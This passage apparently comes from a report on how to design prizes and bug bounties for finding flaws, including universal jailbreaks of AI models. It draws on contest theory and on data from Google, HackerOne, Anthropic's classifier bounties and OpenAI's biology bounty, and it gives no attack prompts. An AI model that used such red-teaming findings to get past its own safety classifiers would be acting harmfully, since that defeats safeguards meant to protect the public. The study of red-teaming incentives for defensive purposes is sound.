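Inviting more people can reduce the chance that anyone finds a flaw, but this is less of a concern when flaws are hard to find. Gersbach and colleagues show that it happens only when each invitee's chance of both searching and succeeding is high enough. The threshold is about 9 per cent in their example with few talented people and about 72 per cent with evenly spread costs. Few participants have such odds against a well-defended model, so an organiser looking for a universal jailbreak can usually invite more people without lowering the chance of a find. The risk is greater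 in a contest with an easy target and a generous prize.

Adding a paid expert can lower the chance of a find, just as inviting another outsider can. Suppose a member of the organiser's own red team searches regardless of the size of the prize and competes for the prize on equal terms. In the example with two outsiders, adding an expert with an 11 per cent chance of success has the same effect as inviting a third outsider, and the chance of a find again falls to 29 per cent. If the organiser pays nobody when its expert finds the flaw, as a bounty does when it treats a flaw its staff have reported as a duplicate, the outsiders' threshold drops further and the chance of a find falls to about 21 per cent. An organiser that hires experts therefore needs them to be good enough to make up for the outsiders they discourage.

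A public bounty is open to anyone, so its organiser can control the number of participants only indirectly. In the model that Oyama and colleagues use, researchers join until the next one would gain nothing, so a larger bounty attracts more of them. Each researcher also submits reports that somebody has to check. In their numerical example, an organiser that ignores the cost of this triage would set a bounty of about 20.5 units and attract 26 experts. An organiser that counts a moderate triage cost would set it at 17.3 and attract 15. Gersbach and colleagues leave triage out, so the best prize in their model is probably too high for a programme that attracts many poor reports.

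Evidence from real contests only partly supports the prediction that rivals discourage everyone. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 software contests that assigned entrants at random. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The effect of rivals also depends on luck. According to *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, a study with laboratory and field experiments, effort rises with the number of contestants when large strokes of good luck are fairly likely, and falls when they are rare. An organiser that needs one excellent attack may therefore gain from having many contestants, even if this discourages most of them.

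The Covid-19 pandemic suddenly enlarged a bounty crowd, as many security researchers lost their jobs or went on leave and had less income to give up by hunting for bugs. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, found that submissions and new researchers both increased on Bugcrowd, one of the two largest bounty platforms. According to Oyama and colleagues' summary of the work, valid duplicates rose disproportionately, which reduced what a researcher could expect to earn from a valid report. The model predicts this crowding, but a rise in duplicates doesn't show that Bugcrowd's customers learned of fewer flaws.

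### Why an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw

If even the cheapest searcher has a real cost, inviting everyone in the world does not guarantee a find. Each new invitee pushes the threshold down towards the lowest cost anyone has, which can be written c_min. People stop joining once the expected winnings only just cover that cost. The average number who search then settles at a finite figure, κ, which solves

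c_min = V × (1 − e^(−qκ)) / κ,

and the chance of a find is 1 − e^(−qκ).

Suppose every searcher succeeds (q = 1) and the prize is twice the lowest cost. Then κ is about 1.59 and the chance of a find is about 0.80. The organiser fails only when nobody searches, which happens about one time in five because everyone expects too many rivals for the effort to be worthwhile. Gersbach and colleagues give a similar case with q = 0.5, a prize of 1 and costs between 0.25 and 1.25. The chance of a find is 48 per cent with 10 invitees, 74 per cent with 100 and 79 per cent with 1,000, and it never passes 79.7 per cent. If costs run from 0 to 1 instead, the chance with 100 invitees is 99.4 per cent.

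People who search for fun therefore matter a great deal in a large crowd. If enough people have no cost, or enjoy the work, the chance of a find approaches certainty and the best prize shrinks towards zero. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that reputation could have the same effect. In practice, these results depend on hobbyists being able to find the flaw, and the model gives them the same chance of doing so, q, as everyone else. When Gersbach and colleagues let q differ between people, those with better odds have higher thresholds, since they can justify giving up more to take part.

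For an unlimited crowd with a positive lowest cost, the best prize has a formula:

V = W × c_min × ln(Wq / c_min) / (Wq − c_min).

At that prize, the chance of missing the flaw is c_min / (Wq). The table applies this formula to a crowd in which the lowest-cost searcher gives up $2,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, like the professional in the earlier example.

| Value of the finding, W | Best prize | Chance of missing the flaw |
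|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,600 | 10% |
| $1 million | $46,500 | 1% |
| $10 million | $69,100 | 0.1% |

A finding worth a hundred times as much justifies a prize less than three times as large, because a big enough crowd makes success likely without a huge reward. An organiser facing a large crowd therefore needs a good idea of how hard the flaw is to find, but not a precise value of W. A person who cares only about money won't search if the prize is below c_min / q, even with no rivals, because the expected winnings wouldn't cover the cost. In the table, that minimum is $10,000. If the chance of success were 2 per cent, it would be $100,000, twice the reward for a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). If a prize below the minimum goes unclaimed, it may be because nobody looked for the flaw.

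### One prize or several

Of all the ways to divide a fixed sum, a single prize attracts the most searchers and so gives the best chance of a find. An equal split between every rank attracts the fewest, because money reserved for a second or third finder is paid only if others also succeed.

The organiser may still prefer to split the money, because doing so also reduces what it pays. *Crowdsearch* gives an example in which two people have search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, anyone who searches succeeds, the finding is worth 2 and the prize fund is 1.

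- With a single prize of 1, the threshold is 0.667, the chance of a find is 89 per cent and the organiser's payoff is 0.889.
- With a first prize of 0.75 and a second of 0.25, the threshold is 0.6 and the chance of a find falls to 84 per cent. The second prize goes out only when both people succeed, which happens 36 per cent of the time, so the average payout falls from 0.89 to 0.72 and the payoff rises to 0.96.

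The split helps here only because the fund of 1 was too large. A single prize of 0.857 gives the same threshold, chance of a find and payoff as the split, and a single prize of 0.667 gives a higher payoff of 1. In this model, an organiser that can choose the size of its prize has no reason to split it. Splitting is useful when the organiser has already announced a total or must offer all the money it received from sponsors.

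OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single universal jailbreak and $10,000 for one using several prompts, so its lower tier paid for a weaker result, not for a second find of the same one. Gersbach and colleagues extend their model to several kinds of flaw by adding up the expected winnings from each, and the total determines who searches. Suppose a person has a 2 per cent chance of winning the $25,000 prize and a 10 per cent chance of winning the $10,000 one. Ignoring rivals, the larger prize adds $500 to their expected winnings and the smaller one adds $1,000. The lower tier could therefore do more to attract people, who might then find the more serious flaw. An organiser can also add to the total by planting flaws of its own, an idea Gersbach and colleagues develop in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*.

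### When nobody knows whether the flaw exists

So far we have assumed that there is a flaw to find. An organiser testing a strong model may not know whether a universal jailbreak exists. Participants don't know either, and they become more pessimistic each time they fail. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) show in *Contests for Experimentation* that this can overturn the case for a single prize.

In the simplest version of their model, two people can search for a flaw over two weeks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the flaw exists, and that each person who searches for a week has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it does. Searching costs each person $900 a week, and the first finder wins $10,000. The organiser announces any success at once. Both people search in the first week, when each can expect to win $2,100 before costs. If both fail, the chance that the flaw exists drops to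 14 per cent. Even someone searching alone could then expect to win only $828 in the second week, less than the $900 cost, so both give up.

Now suppose the organiser keeps the first week's results secret and divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the end. Someone who failed in the first week doesn't know whether the other person succeeded. If the other did, the flaw certainly exists and half the prize is still available. On average across both possibilities, a second week is worth $994, so both continue, and the chance that somebody finds the flaw rises from 42 to 49 per cent.

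Both changes are necessary. If the organiser hides the results but still pays only the first finder, people who keep searching must allow for the chance that someone has already won the prize. Halac and colleagues find that this combination gives weaker incentives than announcing successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty may resemble this case, because it offered the full reward only to the first winner and required a non-disclosure agreement. Unless the company told the remaining participants whether anyone had won, they had to guess whether the $25,000 was still on offer.

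### Paying the first finder

The random draw in *Crowdsearch* reasonably approximates a race to report first only if everyone works at the same speed. If some people are reliably faster, the slower ones have little chance of winning and are likely to drop out.

A random draw gives researchers no reason to hurry, which is a drawback when attackers are looking for the same flaw. In the race that Oyama and colleagues describe, if an attacker exploits a severe flaw first, the company bears the full damage and researchers can no longer earn a bounty for it.

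Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, find that a design between the two maximises total effort. It resembles a raffle in which people who succeed before a certain date have a better chance of winning than those who succeed later. The organiser gives no feedback during the early phase, so that everyone keeps working, and afterwards tells people as soon as they succeed, so that only those who haven't succeeded continue. This would suit a developer collecting attacks to train on, but one that needs to find a single flaw has no use for work done after somebody finds it.

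### When a few findings are worth far more than the rest

The least realistic assumption in *Crowdsearch* may be that people search either at full effort or not at all. Gersbach and colleagues defend it by arguing that entering often has a large fixed cost and that people then work at full effort. AI contests allow much more variation, since an entrant can try one prompt or thousands. In the 2025 agent challenge on Gray Swan's platform, participants averaged about 900 attempts each. A larger prize can attract new participants and make existing ones search harder. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google's higher rewards in 2024 did both.

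*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) directly models how much participants search. Each participant pays for every attempt, sees how good the result is, and either submits it or tries again. The best submission wins. With no limit on attempts, participants keep trying until they get a result in the top n × a / V of all possible results, where n is the number of participants, a is the cost of one attempt, and V is the prize. If two people pay $100 an attempt and compete for $5,000, each keeps trying until they get a result in the top 4 per cent, which takes 25 attempts on average. Together they spend an average of $5,000, the whole value of the prize.

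The best prize depends on what the results are worth to the organiser, although how long people search does not, since participants only need to beat each other. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that adding the same amount to the value of every result leaves the best prize unchanged. Making exceptional results more valuable while keeping the average value the same raises the best prize.

Three hypothetical cases show how much this can matter. In each, two participants pay $100 per attempt, results are worth $5,000 on average, and the organiser gains the value of the best result minus the prize.

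| How the value of results varies | One result in 10,000 is worth at least | Best prize |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between $0 and $10,000 | $9,999 | about $800 |
| Exponentially, so that large values are rare | about $46,000 | $5,000 |
| With a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution) | $250,000 | about $55,600 |

The best prize in the third case is about 68 times the best prize in the first, although the average result is worth the same in both. An organiser that based its prize on the average value of past reports would set the same prize in all three cases. It needs to know how bad the worst flaws could be, and past reports are a poor guide to flaws so rare that they may never have been reported.

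The tail also affects how many people to invite. With unlimited attempts, two participants are best whatever the distribution, because each can search as long as necessary and extra rivals make everyone less selective. If a deadline limits the number of attempts, a heavy tail can make a larger field worthwhile, since each extra person adds another chance of an exceptional result. A bounty open for only a week, as Anthropic's was in May 2025, is closer to the second case.

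## Do larger prizes bring more serious findings?

The best evidence of how strongly people respond to larger prizes comes from Google, since contest models can't show this. In July 2024, the company raised the top rewards in its main bounty programme by about 200 per cent, after barely changing them since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, used its private records to compare findings before and after the rise. The number of flaws found in Google's most sensitive products rose about tenfold, though from a very low base. The total number of flaws found rose by about a third, but the higher rewards may not have caused that increase.

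### Google's reward rise

Google concentrated the increase on the products where a flaw could do the most damage, which it calls Tier 0. The maximum reward there rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier hardly changed. Wang and colleagues studied flaws reported between January 2023 and December 2024, 18 months under the old rewards and six under the new ones. They stopped there because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became popular.

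The study counted each flaw once, however many people reported it. It covered 957 flaws from 487 hunters in the programmes where rewards rose and, for comparison, 367 flaws from 199 hunters in two programmes with unchanged rewards, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software.

Comparing the periods on either side of a dated change is called an event study. Its weakness is that the numbers may have been rising anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the monthly counts before the change and another to the counts after it:

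Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT

Y is the number of flaws reported in a month. T is the number of months since July 2024, and is negative for earlier months. D is 0 before July 2024 and 1 from then on. β₀ is the existing trend, β₁ is any sudden jump in July 2024, and β₂ is any change in the trend. The change in trend matters because a flaw can take months to find, so people who started working harder in July might have had nothing to report until the autumn.

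| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the monthly averages | 12.9 more flaws a month | 3.9 to 22.0 |
| Sudden jump in July 2024 | 13.1 more flaws a month | −2.5 to 28.6 |
| Change in the monthly trend | 3.7 more flaws a month, each month | −0.6 to 8.0 |

The monthly average rose by about 13 flaws, or 37 per cent. But the two estimates that allow for an existing trend have intervals that include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Six months of results under the new rewards may be too few to detect an effect. A further test found that two lines fit the data significantly better than one, but it can't show that the rewards caused the break between them.

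In October 2024, Google also moved its cloud products, which had supplied about 40 per cent of the flaws in the main programme, into their own programme. The publicity may have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws from the data, the increase in the total disappeared. That check is also flawed, because in December Google offered a large grant to a small group of top hunters in the main programme, which drew them away from ordinary bounty work. The evidence that higher rewards increased the total is therefore weak.

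### Which findings increased

Wang and colleagues compared responses across types of flaw using the supply elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the reward brings about 20 per cent more findings. They measured the reward as the average amount Google paid per flaw.

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
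|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 (most sensitive products) | about 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Tier 0 flaws rose from one every three months to more than three a month, and from about 1 per cent of all flaws to about 7 per cent. The estimates of the jump and the change in trend also show a clear increase, which remained significant when Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws. The elasticity is very uncertain because it is based on roughly six flaws before prizes rose and 20 after.

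Whether larger prizes brought more serious findings depends on whether "serious" refers to the product a flaw affects (its tier) or the attack itself (its severity). The number of severe flaws found rose barely more in response to higher rewards than the number of all flaws, and their share of the total didn't change significantly. The clearest effect was that people found more flaws in the products where Google had raised its rewards most, and wrote better reports. Some of them may have switched from products with lower rewards, so raising every reward by the same percentage might not have had this effect.

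The price list also changed in July 2024, from four product groups to five, so some of the rise in Tier 0 flaws could reflect how reviewers labelled them. The rise in high-merit reports is harder to explain this way, because reviewers judge merit separately from tier.

The elasticities are also rough because the average payment depends on which flaws people happen to find as well as on the price list. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76 per cent even though Google's rewards hadn't changed.

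Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of what the extra findings cost. Google paid about $2,500 a month for Tier 0 flaws before it raised rewards and about $55,400 a month afterward. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each extra Tier 0 flaw cost about $17,600. By the same calculation for all flaws, each extra flaw cost more than seven times the old average payment, because Google also paid more for the many flaws it would have received anyway.

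After the surge, Tier 0 and high-merit flaws became less frequent in late 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones, while the total number of flaws found kept growing. Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its bounty programmes that year, up 40 per cent, according to Інше ТВ's *Користувачі самі винні* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The number of people it paid rose by only 13 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

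### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues divided hunters into veterans, who had reported something before July 2024, and newcomers. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after the rise than before, but the drop was no larger than normal turnover would produce. Newcomers found a larger share of the flaws than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023.

The number of newcomers hardly changed, however, and most of them never found a flaw. The difference came from a small group of them who were unusually productive in their first six months. Both newcomers and veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than before. The veterans seem to have shifted their effort to the best-paid targets.

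The productive newcomers may have been more experienced than earlier ones, or worked harder because the rewards were higher. They may also have come from other companies' programmes, in which case some of Google's gain was a loss to those companies. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had no data on what people did elsewhere.

They suggest there are two kinds of bug hunter. Incidental hunters come across flaws while using Google's products for other reasons, and report them if the payment is worth the trouble of writing them up. Professional hunters depend on bounties for much of their income, so they go where the pay is best. Most participants are incidental, which would explain why larger rewards barely increase the total number of reports but bring in many more of the most valuable ones.

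### HackerOne's low average

The main earlier estimate looks very different from the Tier 0 figure. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports made to companies on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020. They estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, and concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money.

Their regression predicts the number of valid reports a programme receives in a month from the logarithm of its average bounty, the programme's age, the company's revenue and other factors. The coefficient on the bounty is between about 0.7 and 0.8. Dividing it by four, the number of valid reports the median programme receives in a month, gives an elasticity just under 0.2. A typical company that doubles its bounties can therefore expect about one extra report every two months.

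Sridhar and Ng used statistical techniques to reduce distortion from some other influences on the result, but did not apply them to the bounty itself. They also had no measure of severity. A company's average bounty rises in a month when people happen to find severe flaws, even if its rates haven't changed, so the estimate partly reflects luck. Sridhar and Ng think the estimate is probably too low. Their model also leaves more than 60 per cent of the variation in monthly reports unexplained.

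Despite these problems, the HackerOne figure is close to the 0.21 that Wang and colleagues found for all flaws at Google. Both numbers mostly describe ordinary findings, since the median bounty in the HackerOne data was only $367. Tier 0 flaws are so rare that even a tenfold increase in them adds little to the total. The average elasticity can therefore be about 0.2 even if the most serious flaws respond much more strongly to bounty size. HackerOne's programme managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that newer hunters care least about price and the best hunters care most.

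### Why hunters move on

Money also has a limited effect because each hunter can find only so much in one programme. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most received a burst of reports soon after launch, followed by a long decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell by about 60 per cent with each tenfold increase in a programme's age.

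A single hunter's chance of finding an m-th flaw in one programme falls roughly as m^(−1.85), while the total reward for finding m flaws grows as m^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it shrinks as m^(−0.45) and at the tenth flaw is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all the programmes a hunter works on, the same calculation gives an expected payoff that grows slowly, as m^0.19. Hunters can therefore expect to earn more by spreading their work over several programmes than by digging deeper into one.

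Maillart and colleagues attribute this pattern to each person's skills and habits of thought. A person finds the flaws their approach is good at revealing and then runs out, while someone else may find different ones. Doubling the number of hunters in a programme was associated with slightly more than double the number of flaws. They advise recruiting new people instead of trying harder to keep those who have already done well. That fits what happened at Google, where productive newcomers accounted for most of the increase in the total.

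New programmes also seem to compete with old ones for reports. In Maillart and colleagues' regressions, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in data that also covered private programmes, but Sridhar's earlier thesis, *Hacking for Good*, reports that new programmes did reduce reports to existing ones. The thesis and the later article also disagree on whether programmes receive fewer reports as they age, so neither result is very secure.

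If hunters do move between programmes, the extra findings one company gets by raising its rewards will overstate what a rise across the industry would bring. Google raised its rewards while its main competitors held theirs steady, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell. If every AI developer doubled its prize for jailbreaks, some of the hunters each hoped to attract would already be working for another developer.

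### What carries over to AI

AI contests also depend on a few very skilled people, so the difference between ordinary and exceptional findings probably carries over, though the exact elasticities are unlikely to. A developer that wants a universal jailbreak should expect more from raising its top prize than from raising every payment.

One difficulty is counting the findings. Google's reviewers could trace several reports to one fault in the code and count it once. With an AI model, many prompts may exploit the same weakness, and people can repeat an unreliable prompt until it works. If an attack works once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success and 300 give a 95 per cent chance. If a larger prize led everyone to make 300 attempts instead of 100, successful reports would rise by about half without anyone discovering a new weakness.

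A jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's CJS scale falls as other tools become able to provide the same help. An organiser comparing the number of serious findings before and after a reward rise would therefore also need to score both sets against the same baseline.

Software flaws become harder to find as a company fixes them one by one. This may be less true of AI products, because developers often replace the whole model, which can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing attention to major software updates and temporarily raising rewards when they come out. The same approach would suit new model releases.

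The biggest difference is that AI tools now do much of the searching. Wang and colleagues chose a period before this happened. HackerOne says that more capable models ended its "human-only submission environment" in February 2026 (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Google's open-source programme, a comparison in the study, stopped accepting reports about products on 1 October 2026 because most of the automated ones were invalid, according to Інше ТВ.

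Automated searching could make the supply of reports respond much more strongly to money than it did in 2024. A person has limited time, but someone running AI agents can buy more searches whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost of computing. The number of distinct flaws found may not grow as fast. If a crowd is useful because its members have different skills, as Maillart and colleagues argue, a thousand agents running on the same model may keep finding the same flaws.

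Some companies have already changed their rewards in response. Google said in April 2026 that its Android and Chrome programmes would favour types of flaw that automated tools still struggle to find, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half in July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw found by a member of the public and $30,000 or more for one found by an invited hunter. If the Google and HackerOne estimates still hold, GitHub will lose few ordinary findings from the public, but it could lose more of the best ones from skilled hunters who haven't yet earned an invitation.

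### Anthropic's larger reward

No AI developer appears to have published a clean comparison of findings before and after a reward change. In its first year of AI bounties, Google received over 140 reports, about one in six of which led to a fix, and paid more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. TechRadar reported that Google's AI-related payments had reached $890,000 by the end of 2025, including $350,000 from a dedicated AI programme launched that year. These totals can't show how hunters responded to larger rewards, since payments also rise when a company pays more for the same number of flaws or accepts new kinds of flaw.

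Anthropic comes closest to answering this question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with bounties of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, open to 405 people selected from 800 applicants. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers four later versions of the defence, which uses smaller AI systems to check conversations and block dangerous ones. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that worked on fewer questions, and added a 5 per cent bonus for each especially detailed answer.

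The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Defence | Maximum reward | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | $25,000 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Reads question and answer together | $25,000 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
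| Adds a cheap first check | $35,000 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | $35,000 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Participants found jailbreaks less often under the larger reward, but this doesn't show that paying more was counterproductive. Anthropic had also changed the defence, replaced four of the eight questions, given participants sample questions with their scoring guides, and made the model easier to access, and any of these changes could have affected the results. Successes per attempt are also a poor measure of a reward's effect, because a larger prize may work mainly by persuading people to make more attempts.

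Against the third defence, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The $35,000 reward either did not attract people with those skills or was not enough to make them work that hard.

A developer that invites its participants could measure the effect of the reward by randomly assigning them to groups with different maximum prizes for breaking the same model, with the same questions and scoring. Since each of Anthropic's campaigns produced at most 13 high-risk jailbreaks, there would probably be too few successes to compare. The developer would learn more from comparing how many hours each group worked and how many questions its best attempts got the model to answer.

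## How do private valuations shape effort, and should the money be split?

The *Crowdsearch* model predicts who will search, but everyone who searches in it works equally hard. To predict how hard people work, economists use the all-pay contest with private valuations. Each participant knows what winning is worth to them but knows only the distribution of the other participants' valuations, and chooses how much effort to put into winning.

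### Why middling participants nearly give up

The number of participants is still n, and v is what winning is worth to one of them. F described search costs earlier, but F(v) is now the share of people whose valuation is v or less. Effort, b(v), is the money value of the time, computing and other income a person gives up. Whoever makes the most effort wins, and nobody gets their effort back.

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026) derive the equilibrium in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*. It takes four steps:

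1. People who value winning more work harder, so a person with valuation v wins if all n − 1 rivals have lower valuations. The chance of that is F(v)^(n−1).
2. This person could instead work as hard as someone with a different valuation, z. They would then win with probability F(z)^(n−1) and expect to gain v × F(z)^(n−1) − b(z).
3. In equilibrium nobody gains by copying someone else's effort, so this expression is largest when z = v. At that point, the cost of slightly more effort equals v multiplied by the extra chance of winning it brings.
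4. A person with a valuation of zero makes no effort. Adding up the small increases between 0 and v gives

b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x dF(x)^(n−1).

If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(x) = x and the formula becomes b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) × v^n. The expected total effort is then (n − 1)/(n + 1), and the expected best effort is (n − 1)/(2n). In the table, one unit is $10,000.

| | Two participants | Ten participants |
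|---|---|---|
| Effort of someone who values winning at $5,000 | $1,250 | $9 |
| Effort of someone who values winning at $9,000 | $4,050 | $3,138 |
| Total effort, on average | $3,333 | $8,182 |
| Best effort, on average | $2,500 | $4,500 |

Having nine rivals instead of one more than doubles total effort, but the person with the $5,000 valuation almost stops trying. The chance that all nine rivals value winning at less than $5,000 is one in 512, so that person's chance of winning is worth less than $10. The person with the $9,000 valuation also tries less, and only people with valuations above about $9,300 work harder. This fits the software contests that Boudreau and colleagues studied, where extra rivals improved the performance of the most skilled contestants and worsened that of most others.

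With ten participants, the winner supplies 55 per cent of the effort on average, and the losers supply the rest unpaid. The losers' work benefits a developer that wants many attacks to train on, but not one that needs only the best attack.

A fixed cost of taking part reduces participation further. If joining means giving up c, Boosey and colleagues' formula for the lowest valuation v* at which anyone joins is v* × F(v*)^(n−1) = c. Someone exactly at that threshold wins only if nobody else joins. With c at $1,000, the threshold is about $3,160 when the organiser invites two people and about $7,940 when it invites ten, of whom only two would take part on average.

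People in experiments exaggerate this pattern. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested the theory in a laboratory and found that total effort was about what it predicts, but individual effort did not rise smoothly with ability. Low-ability participants did little or nothing, and high-ability ones tried too hard.

The model assumes that whoever puts in the most effort always wins. Red-teaming involves luck, so a Tullock contest, in which each person's chance of winning is their share of the total output, is sometimes a better description. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, from September 2026, uses a Tullock contest. A middling participant in this kind of contest always has some chance of winning, so the drop from $1,250 to $9 is an extreme case.

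A first-finder bounty resembles the all-pay model if effort mostly makes hunters faster. Because anyone can enter, a hunter of average ability who expects many competitors has good reason to spend only an evening on it. A leaderboard that pays down to 100th place, as Gray Swan's did in 2025, gives the same hunter a realistic rank to aim for, but leaves less money for the top prizes.

### When cash is only part of the value

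Suppose a win is worth $10,000 to someone, but only $2,000 of that is cash and the rest is reputation and access. Doubling the cash raises the value of winning by a fifth, to $12,000. If cash makes up the same share of everyone's valuation, all valuations rise by a fifth, nobody's chance of winning changes, and, according to the formula, everyone's effort rises by a fifth.

If findings rise in proportion to effort, the supply elasticity in this example is 0.2, close to what Wang and colleagues measured for all flaws at Google. One possible explanation for the low estimates is that hunters respond fully to the value of winning, but a company's cash is only a small part of that value.

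The estimates don't prove this, though. If each extra hour is more of a burden to a hunter than the one before, so that the total burden grows with the square of effort, the same doubling of cash raises effort by only about 10 per cent. Cash would then have to make up 44 per cent of the value of winning to produce an elasticity of 0.2. Hunters may also run out of flaws they know how to find. No version of this argument explains the much stronger response in Google's most sensitive products.

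A second doubling of the cash in the example, from $4,000 to $8,000, would raise the value of winning by a third. Doubling the cash should therefore motivate participants more where cash already makes up most of the value of winning. It probably does in OpenAI's biology bounty, because a non-disclosure agreement stops winners from showing anyone what they found. Doubling that reward to $50,000 probably motivated participants more than doubling the cash on a public leaderboard would, because a high rank there is also useful on a CV. An organiser with a leaderboard can motivate participants more cheaply by making the ranking more prestigious.

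### One prize or several

In *Crowdsearch*, a single prize attracts the most searchers. Whether it also makes them work hardest depends on how the cost of effort grows. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) assume that the organiser has a fixed prize budget and wants to maximise total effort. Participants differ in their cost of effort, and each knows only their own.

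They reach three results:

- If each extra hour costs the same as the last (linear costs), the organiser should put all the money into one prize, however ability varies.
- If each extra hour costs less than the last (concave costs), one prize is again best.
- If each extra hour costs more than the last (convex costs), two or more prizes may be best, depending on the number of participants, the spread of abilities and how fast costs rise.

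The table uses their example of three participants competing for a fund of 1. The cost of effort varies evenly between people, from 0.5 for the most able to 1 for the least able. The split gives the winner 63 per cent of the fund and the runner-up 37 per cent, the best division when costs rise with the square of effort.

| Participant | Linear costs, one prize | Linear costs, split | Rising costs, one prize | Rising costs, split |
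|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most able (cost 0.5) | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Middling (cost 0.75) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weak (cost 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Average participant | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The second prize makes the most able participant work less, because coming second is no longer so bad. It makes the others work harder, because they have a better chance of coming second than first. With linear costs, the top participant's effort falls by more than the others' effort rises. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the top participant, who was already working hardest, cuts back less, and the others' increase is slightly larger than the top participant's reduction. In this example, the best split adds only about 4 per cent to total effort, and it would hurt an organiser that wants the single best attack, since the top performer does a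 quarter less.

In Moldovanu and Sela's example with rising costs, two prizes with no entry fee produce more total effort than one prize with a fee. A fee can keep out weak participants, who gain most from the second prize, but any fee in this example reduces total effort.

For someone writing prompts by hand in the evenings, each further hour is probably harder to spare, because it takes time from sleep or paid work. Someone running AI agents sets them up once and then buys computing at a steady price, so the cost of each further hour is closer to constant or falling. As agents do more of the searching, the case for a single prize gets stronger.

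Other assumptions also favour a single prize. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) lets participants choose how risky an approach to take, and finds that one prize brings the most effort for a wide range of effort costs, including rising ones. Jailbreak hunters make that choice when they decide between varying a prompt that nearly worked and trying an untested idea. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies identical participants. If the organiser cares about the quality of each result in proportion to the prize it pays for it, one prize is best whatever the effort costs. If it cares about average quality and effort costs rise, it should pay the same prize to everyone except the last-placed participant. An organiser that cares about both should pay a larger first prize, equal prizes for everyone in the middle, and nothing for last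 place.

In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's repeated-search model, people keep trying until they get a good enough result. Any division of a fixed prize fund produces the same searching and the same results as a single prize, as long as last place earns nothing. This model is perhaps the closest to jailbreak hunting, and it suggests that organisers of contests with unlimited attempts can choose the split for other reasons, such as publicity.

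For large contests, Olszewski and Siegel (2016, *Effort-Maximizing Contests*) recommend many prizes of different sizes if participants dislike risk or find each additional unit of effort harder than the last. They recommend a few top prizes if participants like risk or find additional effort progressively easier. Gray Swan's overall leaderboard, which pays 100 places, suits a crowd of part-time human testers, while a reward for the first universal jailbreak suits a few well-equipped specialists.

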